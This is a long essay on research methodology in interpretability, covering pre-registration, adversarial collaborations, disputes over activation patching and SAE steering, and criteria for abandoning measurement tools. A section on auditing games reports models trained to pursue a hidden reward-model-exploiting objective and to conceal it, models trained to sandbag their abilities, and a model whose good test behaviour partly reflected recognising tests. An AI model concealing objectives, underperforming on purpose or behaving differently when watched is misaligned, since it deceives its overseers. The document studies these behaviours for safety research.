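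They also criticise papers that measure something very rigorously without showing that it tracks the property of interest. An example from their own team is tanh regularisation, a change to SAE training. Summary statistics made it look promising, and the team realised the statistics were misleading only when they looked at the features themselves. If they had registered those statistics as the test, the change would have passed.

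The usual reply to the worry about exploration is that only confirmatory claims need registering. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say this explicitly, and Olah and Jermyn don't seem to disagree, since they write that a significance test should examine a "hopefully pre-registered" hypothesis. This answers the worry as long as reviewers don't treat unregistered work as inferior. Socart fears that they will, and that supervisors will then steer students towards safe, confirmatory projects.

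A metric can be misleading even if it was registered in advance, so researchers need to test it first on cases with known answers. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares the representations of different models, reports that its code passed only four of six such checks before the team analyzed real data. The team could then amend the plan before the results gave them a reason to prefer one metric over another.

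Olah and Jermyn suggest that a qualitative finding is trustworthy if it shows a "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to come from chance or from the instrument. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope, it didn't matter how many dull samples he had also looked at. They add that the pattern must not come from another source, so they exclude some saliency maps whose outlines come from the photograph. Many latents in random transformers fail this test similarly because their structure comes from the text.

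Free exploration alone can't show that a network has no structure, because a researcher may fail to notice a pattern that is there.

### A sample registration

Suppose a team has explored a coding model with a billion parameters, found nothing, and now wants to test the claim that it lacks structure. The following plan uses invented numbers:

| Item | What the team registers |
|---|---|
| Claim | Three named methods will find no description smaller than 10% of the weights that predicts how ablations change the model's output |
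| Capability | The model must solve at least 60% of 500 programming problems written after its training |
| Settings | Three layers, two dictionary sizes and five seeds for the SAEs, with a similar list for parameter decomposition and a method that allows curved features |
| Score | Correlation between predicted and measured effects of 1,000 new ablations, chosen at random |
| Sensitivity check | Another team hides 40 circuits in copies of the model, and the methods together must find at least 36 |
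| Null check | The same procedure may report structure in at most 1 of 20 randomised copies |
| Claim fails | Any method scores 0.5 or more at any listed setting |
| Claim passes | Every method scores below 0.2 at every listed setting |
| Inconclusive | The best score lies between 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Unscoreable | The model or the methods fail one of the three checks |
| Changes | The team may amend the plan publicly until it sees the first score from the main test |
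| Record | A public registry holds the plan, and the other team keeps the locations of the hidden circuits secret |

The predictions must come from the description alone. Otherwise, a method could measure each ablation, return the result as its prediction, and pass as trivially as McCann's integrated gradients. The null check covers the whole procedure because three methods with many settings have more chances to raise a false alarm than one method.

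If the claim passes, the team should report that these methods found no structure at this precision. Even if the methods detected 36 of 40 planted mechanisms, the 95% interval for their true detection rate would run from about 77% to 96%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a reader who began with a 10% probability that the model has no structure should raise it to between 31% and 73%. Mechanisms produced by training may also be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the reader should raise it by less.

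## Experiments designed jointly by opposing researchers

A registered plan stops a team from changing its test, but people who disagree with the team can still reject the test as unfair. If sceptics registered a study and found no structure in a model, believers in structure could say the sceptics picked weak tools. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design the study together, and each side states beforehand what its view predicts.

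### Rules for working with an opponent

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted such experiments because he disliked the usual exchange of critical papers and replies, in which hardly anyone admits a mistake. In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published an early example, about a problem in which people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about social justice. Many judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the error largely disappears if people estimate how many of 100 such women fit each description, while Kahneman expected it to survive in many cases. Mellers acted as arbiter.

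They also published rules for other researchers, which come down to five steps:

1. The opponents agree on the exact point in dispute and on a first experiment that bears on it.
2. Each side writes down what it expects, which results would change its mind at least a little, and how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter keeps the record.
3. The arbiter settles disagreements about the design and controls the data.
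4. Everyone accepts in advance that the first experiment will be inconclusive. Each side may then propose another one.
5. All of them publish together, whatever the outcome. If one side pulls out, the arbiter may publish with the other and report what happened.

The fourth rule is the cleverest, because people who dislike a result nearly always think of a reason the experiment was flawed, and under this rule they have to turn that reason into a new test. It doesn't guarantee agreement, though. After the Linda experiments, both men could cite results in their favor, and they still disagreed about what the results meant.

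A later collaboration went better. In 2010 Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that people's day-to-day happiness stops rising at an income of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found that it keeps rising. With Mellers as mediator, Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the data together, and in 2023 they reported that happiness levels off only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people. The 2010 questions distinguished degrees of unhappiness well, but most happy people gave the top answers, so any further rise in their happiness could not be measured. Kahneman changed his view. It probably helped that the two men had been measuring different things without realising it.

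### The Cogitate study of consciousness

The best-known adversarial collaboration tested two theories of consciousness. According to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and IIT's supporters expect to find it mainly at the back of the cortex. According to global neuronal workspace theory (GNWT), we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely in a sudden burst called ignition, in which the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, plays a major part.

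ARC-COGITATE's web page *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which has the same title as the eventual paper, traces the project from a meeting in Seattle in 2018 to publication in *Nature* seven years later. Giulio Tononi, who leads work on integrated information theory, and Stanislas Dehaene, who leads work on global neuronal workspace theory, helped develop the predictions. Both also signed the detailed plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published before the results came out, in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Three researchers committed to neither theory led the consortium and wrote the first draft of the paper, which the theorists then discussed.

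The study's designers meant to keep supporters of the theories away from the data. They didn't entirely succeed, since ARC-COGITATE lists Melanie Boly both as a proponent of IIT and as a principal investigator at one of the sites that recorded from patients.

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the experiment. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They scanned 120 of these people with functional MRI, measured magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients. They used a third of the data to refine the analysis and the rest to test three registered predictions:

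| Question | IIT's prediction | Result | GNWT's prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where can a classifier read what a person sees? | Best at the back of the cortex, with no gain from adding prefrontal data | Held | In the prefrontal cortex too | Held for the type of picture but mostly not for its orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Held at a small share of electrodes | Prefrontal bursts when the picture appears and when it disappears | Only the first burst appeared |
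| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Failed | Prefrontal and picture-specific areas, briefly | Failed on the registered measure but held on a second one |

In the electrode recordings, a classifier could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy using the back of the cortex and about 70% using the prefrontal cortex. But it could identify which way a face was pointing only from the back of the cortex, and the agreed pass mark required both. This question posed less risk to IIT because the plan had classed it as non-critical for that theory.

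The second failure is the most damaging for GNWT. None of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts, although the same analysis could detect the pattern and found it at ten electrodes elsewhere in the brain. IIT did better on this question, but only 8 of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces stayed active for as long as the face was visible. IIT's prediction about synchrony failed outright, because the synchrony that Ferrante and colleagues found at the back of the cortex was brief and mostly a by-product of the initial response to the picture.

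#### Did anyone change their mind?

No leading supporter of either theory seems to have abandoned it. In 2023 Christof Koch, a supporter of IIT, conceded a 25-year-old bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would by then have found a clear neural signature of consciousness. Nautilus connects the concession with the Cogitate results, but the bet was about the whole field, and Koch went on working with Tononi. The study also did not make everyone friendlier. PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes the debate as acrimonious at times, with a low point in 2023. That September, 124 researchers signed a letter that called IIT pseudoscience, partly on the grounds that the tested predictions did not follow from the theory's core.

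Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the theories' mathematical or computational cores are hard to test directly, so they tested claims about where in the brain consciousness arises. A theorist can revise such a claim and keep the core. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, an assessment from October 2026, reports that supporters of GNWT have published their own reading of the data. It concludes that neither theory's central prediction survived intact, and that poor sensitivity can't explain the missing burst, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when pictures appeared. It also notes that the consortium declined to name a winner and treated the results as a soft falsification in Lakatos's sense.

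That verdict seems right. A reader with no stake in either theory should now trust both sets of claims about the brain less, and the supporters cannot claim they predicted something else. The two camps are still willing to test their theories together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, February 2026) sets out a further test in monkeys and mice. Its authors include Koch, Tononi and the GNWT supporter Lionel Naccache.

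Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, identify a problem that joint experiments cannot remove. To test a theory of consciousness, researchers use brain data to predict what a person experiences, then compare the prediction with what they infer from the person's reports. If the brain were replaced with a system that gives the same reports but works differently inside, the inference would stay the same while the prediction changed, so a theory that passes for the brain would fail for the substitute. Researchers could avoid this by basing the prediction on the reports themselves, but then the theory could never fail.

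Interpretability researchers are better off because they can change a network's internals and see what happens. The two networks draw the same skull, but a correct account of one would wrongly predict the effect of changing weights in the other. Opponents should therefore predict the effects of interventions as well as the outputs.

### Does patching find a mechanism or create one?

Instead of working together, interpretability researchers have usually settled disputes by publishing separate papers. One dispute concerns patching along a single direction. Researchers run a network on inputs A and B, and change B's activations *h* only along a direction *v* of length 1:

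patched *h* = *h*(B) + (*p*(A) − *p*(B))*v*

where *p* is how far each input's activations extend along *v*. A method called distributed alignment search (DAS) finds the *v* that best makes the network answer B as if one feature of the input had come from A. If it works, researchers often conclude that *v* is where the network stores that feature.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion can be wrong, and they built a tiny network to show why. It has three hidden units and simply copies its input to its output. The first unit copies the input, but nothing reads it. The second is always zero, although the output would count it twice if it weren't. The third copies the input and passes it on, so

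output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

On an input of 1, the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. Patching the third unit from a run on 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units instead gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second, which the network normally never uses.

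They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Anna, Tom and the keys. They used DAS to find directions for the order of the two names, one inside an MLP layer (a block of neurons that transforms the activations) and one in the residual stream (the main channel between layers). Part of each direction has no influence on the later components that matter, so they also patched without that part:

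| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A loss of 100% means the network no longer prefers either name. Most of the MLP direction's effect depends on activity that can't normally reach the output, and patching the whole layer has no useful effect. Makelov and colleagues call the direction an illusion. After replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with a stronger effect.

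#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They reproduced the main numbers but counted changed answers instead of lost preference. By that measure the MLP direction scores 4%, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure, so they think the result shouldn't have misled anyone. They also show that measuring lost preference can exaggerate an effect. If a network's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, it has lost half its preference, but its answer hasn't changed.

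Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that several components usually contribute to an answer, so three components that each removed half the preference would reliably change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also use the tiny network to argue against the researchers who devised it. Everyone agrees that the network's third unit carries the signal. But if one removes the disconnected part of that unit's direction and patches along the remainder, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would misclassify a genuine mechanism as an illusion.

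This objection depends on leaving the remainder shorter than the original direction. Patching along a direction normally uses a vector of length 1, and with that correction the output is 5. However, the illusory diagonal then gives 5 as well. So in this network the test either rejects the genuine direction or accepts the false one, and neither side can use the example to show that the test works.

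A joint study could have started with larger networks in which a third party had planted the feature at a known place. Each side would have labelled directions as genuine or illusory without knowing where the feature was. They could also have patched three MLP layers at once to see whether the answers changed. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained directions to change a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that such a direction may work only for the facts used to find it. A joint design would have tested it on new facts.

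The two groups would still have disagreed about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues say that a pathway only a patch can activate is still a fact about the network. That's true, and it matters to someone who wants to know what a network could be made to do. But Makelov and colleagues have the better argument about how GPT-2 normally completes the sentence, because both sides agree that the MLP layer contributes almost nothing.

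### Are SAEs worse at steering than simple methods?

Several of the same researchers were soon involved in another dispute. In January 2025 Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of steering a model so that it brings a chosen concept into its answers. They took 500 concepts from automatically written SAE labels and steered two Gemma-2 models towards each one. A language model then rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*), and they combined the ratings as

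score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the score zero. On average, asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, and LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, scored 0.615. The difference between average activations with and without the concept, one of the simplest steering directions, scored 0.239, and SAEs scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the SAEs scored low partly because of poor labels.

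Two groups replied that SAEs had not had a fair chance. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguished latents that mainly detect something in the input from latents that affect the output, and kept only the latter. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels. They matched latents with the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches. The results for the larger Gemma model are hard to compare:

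| | AxBench | Arad and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 automatic labels | The same labels, without latents that barely affect the output | Well-matched tags such as "baseball" |
| Layers | 20 and 31 | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |
| SAE scores | 0.191 and 0.140 | 0.546 and 0.470 | Close to LoRA on several sites |
| LoRA scores | 0.602 and 0.580 | Copied from AxBench | Copied from AxBench |

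Arad and colleagues credit their filter for the improvement, but their SAEs scored 0.293 and 0.387 without it, well above AxBench's figures. At layer 31, three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from some other difference in the setup. Both replies also compare SAEs on selected latents with LoRA on AxBench's full list. Easier concepts might have helped LoRA too, as they did prompting, which improved with the new labels and stayed ahead of SAEs.

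The groups even disagree about what AxBench did. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one steering strength for all latents, and they cite this as a reason for tuning each latent separately. The AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength for every concept. The groups could have resolved this by email. Steering strength does matter. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) find in *Look Before You Steer* that latents differ in how much steering they need and that some barely respond within the range tested.

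A joint design would have tested every method, including LoRA and the simple difference of averages, on the same concepts. The two sides would have contributed equal numbers of concepts, and a third party would have added some that neither side had seen. Every method would have had the same number of tuning attempts. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the usual statistical scores often fail to pick the best latents for steering, so SAE supporters should have chosen how to select latents before seeing the test concepts.

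The opponents should also have checked the judge. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a model towards "cavalry", it wrote about a horse that was ready to eat, but the judge gave the answer zero for the concept. Human raters who didn't know which method had produced each answer could have shown whether such errors favour one method.

If SAEs had nearly matched LoRA under these conditions, AxBench's researchers would have had to blame the labels rather than the SAEs. If the gap had stayed large, the replies would have shown mainly that some latents steer well. Jørgensen and Hansen's evidence is limited to Gemma, since they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same approach. Current evidence supports the narrower conclusion that well-chosen latents steer much better than AxBench's average suggests, but that prompting still works better.

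### Searching for a planted objective

In an auditing game, one team secretly plants something in a model and other teams try to find it. Because there is a known right answer, the two sides don't need to agree on a theory.

In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that rate chatbots' answers. One invented flaw was that these systems gave recipes higher ratings if they included chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing. Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it.

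Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, conversations with the model and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. This suggests that access matters a great deal. It is weaker evidence that interpretability tools help, because the training data contained documents that described the flaws, and a team could succeed by finding those documents without understanding anything inside the network.

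The teams also knew that there was probably something to find in the model, and with no normal models in the game, they could not make a false accusation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 game led by the UK AI Security Institute, addressed this by mixing normal models with ones trained to hide their abilities. The auditors could not reliably tell them apart. Extra training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the normal models too, which led to false accusations.

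Auditing games are only a partial substitute for adversarial collaboration. They can show how often a tool finds what someone planted in a model, but they can't settle whether an unaltered model has structure. A joint experiment can start by using these games to check the tools.

### A protocol for a supposedly structureless model

Suppose sceptics say that a coding model has no structure, and a group of believers disagrees. The following trial uses invented numbers.

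A third group, such as a government institute, trains a new model from the sceptics' recipe, so that neither side has studied it beforehand. The group releases the model only after both sides have signed the plan. An arbiter whom both sides accept keeps the data.

The supplier also makes 40 altered copies. Twenty contain a planted mechanism that the copy demonstrably uses, and the other 20 get the same amount of extra training but no planted mechanism. Random networks wouldn't work as blind controls, because anyone could recognise them by asking for a line of code. To plant the mechanisms, the supplier could adapt the method Rohan Gupta and colleagues used in 2024 to train small transformers to carry out known circuits for the InterpBench benchmark.

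Each side approves the controls it might later complain about. The believers approve the types of planted mechanism, because if the tools find nothing in the real model, they will be tempted to say that its mechanisms are harder to find than the planted ones. The sceptics approve the copies with no planted mechanism, since they will be tempted to call anything the tools find in the real model a by-product of the method.

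The believers then try to sort the 40 copies. To pass, they must identify at least 18 of the 20 copies with planted mechanisms and wrongly flag at most one of the other 20. Someone who tossed a coin for each copy would pass about once in 250 million attempts.

Next, they study the original model for three months and submit a description much shorter than its weights. A program uses the description to predict the effects of 1,000 new interventions, half of them chosen by each side. The sceptics enter a rival program that may use simple statistics, such as how active each component usually is, but no account of how the model works. Both sides agree in advance on how to read each outcome:

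| Outcome | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| The believers cannot sort the copies | The tools failed. The believers stop citing them as evidence of structure, and the sceptics cannot claim that the model has none. |
| They sort the copies, and the description wins by the agreed margin | The sceptics lose. |
| They sort the copies, and the description does no better than simple statistics | The believers lose. |
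| The description wins by less than the margin | The result is inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment. |

The losing side should revise its view by a definite amount, but it shouldn't have to abandon that view completely. Suppose both sides agree to assume that the procedure reports structure 90% of the time when it exists and 5% of the time when it doesn't. The believers start with a 5% probability that the model has no structure, and the sceptics with 60%. By Bayes' rule, the believers should raise their figure to 33% if the procedure reports no structure, and the sceptics should lower theirs to 8% if it reports structure. Both sides write these numbers down before the trial, and the arbiter publishes them with the results.

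If the believers lose, they may say that the planted mechanisms were too easy. They can test this by asking the supplier to plant harder ones and then trying to sort a new set of copies. If their tools miss the harder mechanisms, their excuse was valid and they can take back part of the concession. Otherwise, they have to accept the larger figure.

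## When to give up a way of measuring structure

The believers in that trial have agreed to stop citing their tools as evidence if they can't sort the altered copies. They would still have to decide whether to repair the tools, build different ones, or conclude that looking for structure inside networks was a mistake.

### An instrument, a theory or the whole enterprise

A researcher can stop using SAEs and still believe that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. Another can reject that theory and look instead for curved features or for mechanisms in the weights. Both are still doing mechanistic interpretability, which a researcher gives up only by no longer trying to explain networks by their internal mechanisms.

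The history of temperature shows that these decisions can be made separately. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault stopped trusting mercury thermometers at high temperatures. Physicists later abandoned caloric, the fluid that many of them had thought heat was made of, but they kept measuring temperature throughout. They also kept using the air thermometer long after they had dropped caloric, even though Pierre-Simon Laplace had relied on caloric in 1821 to argue that air thermometers show true temperatures.

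An SAE, its scores and the assumptions that connect those scores to facts about a network make up a measurement framework. Sometimes it is enough to drop a score rather than the whole framework. The results on random networks, for example, mostly discredit the label scores.

### Checking a thermometer without a better one

To check whether a thermometer is right, we would have to compare it with the true temperature, which we learn from thermometers. Chang (2004), in *Inventing Temperature*, calls this the problem of nomic measurement. We want to know a quantity *X* that we can't observe, so we observe *Y* and use a law *X* = *f*(*Y*). To test the law, we would already need to know *X*.

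This was a practical problem. Suppose three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772 the Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to find out which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. He mixed equal amounts of freezing and boiling water, which should give a temperature exactly halfway between them, or 40 on his scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he chose mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc thought, and René-Just Haüy's implied that it was cooler. Nobody could tell which of the three was right without a thermometer they already trusted.

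Regnault asked for less. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. He varied things that shouldn't matter, such as the glass around the mercury:

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 100° | 100.00° | 100.00° |
| 200° | 201.25° | 199.70° |
| 250° | 253.00° | 250.05° |
| 300° | 305.72° | 301.08° |
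| 350° | 360.50° | 354.00° |

At the top of the range, the two mercury thermometers differed by 6.5 degrees. Regnault then compared two air thermometers, one filled with air about a quarter less dense than the other's, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to 340 degrees. He chose air thermometers for temperatures above 100 degrees.

This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, since a thermometer with a painted needle that always points to 20 would also agree perfectly with its copies. Granados Mateo adds in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that experimenters can always think of another condition to vary, so at some point they have to judge that the agreement is good enough to build on. But failure was informative, because if temperature is a real property, an object has only one temperature at a time, and two instruments that disagree can't both be right.

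### Do SAEs agree with one another?

The random seed is to an SAE what the type of glass was to Regnault's thermometers. It has nothing to do with the network under study, so it shouldn't change which features researchers find there. But two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds shared only about 30% of their features, so if an SAE is supposed to list a network's features, it fails Regnault's test badly.

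The case against SAEs is weaker if they measure regions rather than the individual directions within them. Measurements on GPT-2 suggest that different runs often find the same region and only divide it differently, so researchers can reasonably make this more modest claim instead. They should then test it as strictly as the old one, because almost any instrument will pass if its users may redefine what it measures after each failure.

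Users of mercury thermometers could have made their readings agree by all using the same kind of glass. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they share one public set of SAEs, such as Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma models. Sharing SAEs makes papers easier to compare, but the researchers agree on the latents only because they share an arbitrary choice of seed.

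Differences between small and large SAEs need more careful interpretation. When Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, about a third of them carried information that the smaller one missed. That alone doesn't break Regnault's rule, because a coarse instrument can miss details and still measure the rest correctly. Feature splitting is a more serious problem, because SAEs of different sizes describe the same part of the network differently.

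### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and other interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they would put less effort into basic research on SAEs. They had spent much of 2024 improving SAEs without knowing how well SAEs worked, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check against. So they had looked for a task that people outside interpretability care about and on which they expected SAEs to do well.

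They chose the task of detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, using a 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 prompts from other sources, including two jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

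The team compared a simple method, a linear probe on the model's activations, with a probe that could use only a few SAE latents. They predicted that the SAE probe would work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts should be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

The prediction was wrong. The performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

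Part of the problem was lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar prompts, it put roughly one pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the probe trained on the original activations.

The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. In an early version of the data, only the harmless prompts included questions, and the team noticed this because one of the most useful SAE latents responded to question marks. They fixed the data before the final test, so the linear probe also benefited from a flaw found using the SAE. They also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the linear probe. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case a correct list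 of features would give a sparse probe little advantage.

Smith and colleagues say this result alone would not have changed their plans. But others had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, removing knowledge from models and, in AxBench, steering. Most of the successes came from narrow tasks, such as controlling a model's use of regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a great advance, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

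This was a sensible way to decide. The team had an interest in the success of SAEs, picked a task that should have suited SAEs, and reported the failure. But they had not said in advance how many failures would be enough. Their conditions for returning to SAEs, a particularly promising direction or significant progress on the core problems, are vague enough that supporters and critics could disagree for years about whether anyone had met them.

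#### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025, the same team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They gave up complete reverse engineering as their main goal and proposed to work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that should track the real goal. They had previously judged SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, but they write that they never knew how low the error had to be or what reducing it would let them do.

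Their main example comes from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, but largely because it had become good at recognising tests. Researchers computed a direction from the difference between activations on test-like prompts and on realistic ones. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple subtraction.

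In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Neel Nanda summed up what his team had learned about SAEs. He called them "actually pretty great" for suggesting explanations researchers hadn't expected, but said they do worse than linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

The team knows that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only when a model writes "I should lie now" would get a perfect score on some tests but miss every lie told without that sentence. The team also recommends stopping after about two weeks to check whether an exploratory project is making progress, and accepts that this may mean missing some breakthroughs.

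In March the team gave one of its methods for measuring structure lower priority. In December it changed its goal and said the new approach wasn't really mechanistic interpretability. Neither decision was based on evidence that capable networks lack structure, and the team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with more time.

### A field that changed its mind twice

Christopher Potts thinks that interpretability researchers both adopted and later dropped SAEs without enough evidence. He dates the enthusiasm from May 2024, when Anthropic released a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one latent. Nobody had checked whether a simple prompt would have done as well. Critical evaluations had little influence until prominent users of SAEs published their own in March 2025, when opinion turned abruptly against the method. Potts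 compares this to concluding that carpentry is useless after learning that jigsaws are good only for curves. He would have preferred researchers to spread their effort over many methods throughout.

Potts co-developed a competing method and helped create AxBench, so he isn't a neutral judge. He seems right about the adoption of SAEs. His criticism of the move away from them applies less to DeepMind's team, which ran a fair test and kept SAEs for some purposes, than to people who treated its announcement as a verdict on the field. He also points out that researchers had spent only about four years reverse engineering large language models, a project that might take 40 or 400 years.

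Others defend the original ambition. Leo Gao, in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that fully understanding a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to work out what the model is doing. He cites progress towards simpler circuits that describe models more faithfully, including his own work on models trained to have sparse circuits. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that interpretability methods have extra overhead and then must compete on task scores with methods that don't try to explain anything. The work that scores best survives, but it may not be the work that produced understanding. DeepMind's team has a partial answer, because a proxy task can test understanding directly, as in the auditing game where teams searched a model for a planted objective.

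The main laboratories had not agreed on an approach by late 2026. DeepMind's team had chosen pragmatism, while Gao, who works at OpenAI, was arguing for the ambitious approach in a personal capacity. Anthropic still used SAEs alongside newer tools. In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) reported in May that a feature's connections to later parts of a model help predict whether it will steer behaviour, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" in June and presented a new version that averages over a turn of conversation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that turns activations into ordinary sentences, partly because the outputs of SAEs are still hard to read. The sentences are easier to read, but the model that writes them can produce false statements. In November, Barez and colleagues treated the pragmatic and ambitious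 approaches as two of several current options.

### Five exit criteria

Researchers would argue less about whether to leave if they had agreed beforehand on what would make them leave. The thresholds below are suggestions, and a team should adjust them before it sees any results:

| Criterion | Measure | Failing result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from null models | The tool's score on the trained network and on 100 randomised copies | Five or more copies score at least as high as the trained network | Random networks preserve structure from the text, and a tool may be reading it correctly |
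| Agreement across training runs | Share of latent activity that comes from latents with a counterpart in five independent runs | Less than 80% | Tools can agree on the same mistake |
| Recovery of planted structure | Share of planted mechanisms found, including rare ones | Less than 90% | Planted mechanisms may be easier or harder to find than natural ones |
| Advantage over simple baselines | Results on ten tasks chosen by the tool's supporters | The tool wins on one task or none | A true description can lose to a useful shortcut |
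| New predictions from repairs | One registered prediction from each of the last three repairs | None comes true | Supporters can register easy predictions |

#### Null models and agreement

A tool that one score can't distinguish from its null model may still pass on another score. On the largest Pythia model, for example, label scores barely separated the trained version from random ones, but the entropy of the latents did distinguish them. Researchers should therefore drop the label score first, and drop the SAE only if no relevant score separates trained networks from random ones.

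Agreement should count frequently active latents more heavily than rarely active ones, for a reason Smith and colleagues give when discussing label scores. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and an SAE has 100,000 latents. The SAE could use 99,000 latents for particular pairs of words and the remaining 1,000 to reconstruct everything in an unreadable way. An average over latents would make this SAE look 99% interpretable, although a reader would understand almost none of what was active on a typical sentence. Weighting each latent by how often it is active prevents this.

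Agreement also has to come from independent starting points, which the archetypal SAEs lacked.

#### Planted structure and baselines

SAEs currently recover planted structure poorly. On the realistic version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, even the best SAE design found fewer than half of the features. Defenders can fairly object that random directions in 100 dimensions don't resemble a language model. They should then name a more realistic test and say what result they expect, as the believers had to do when they approved the planted mechanisms in the joint trial.

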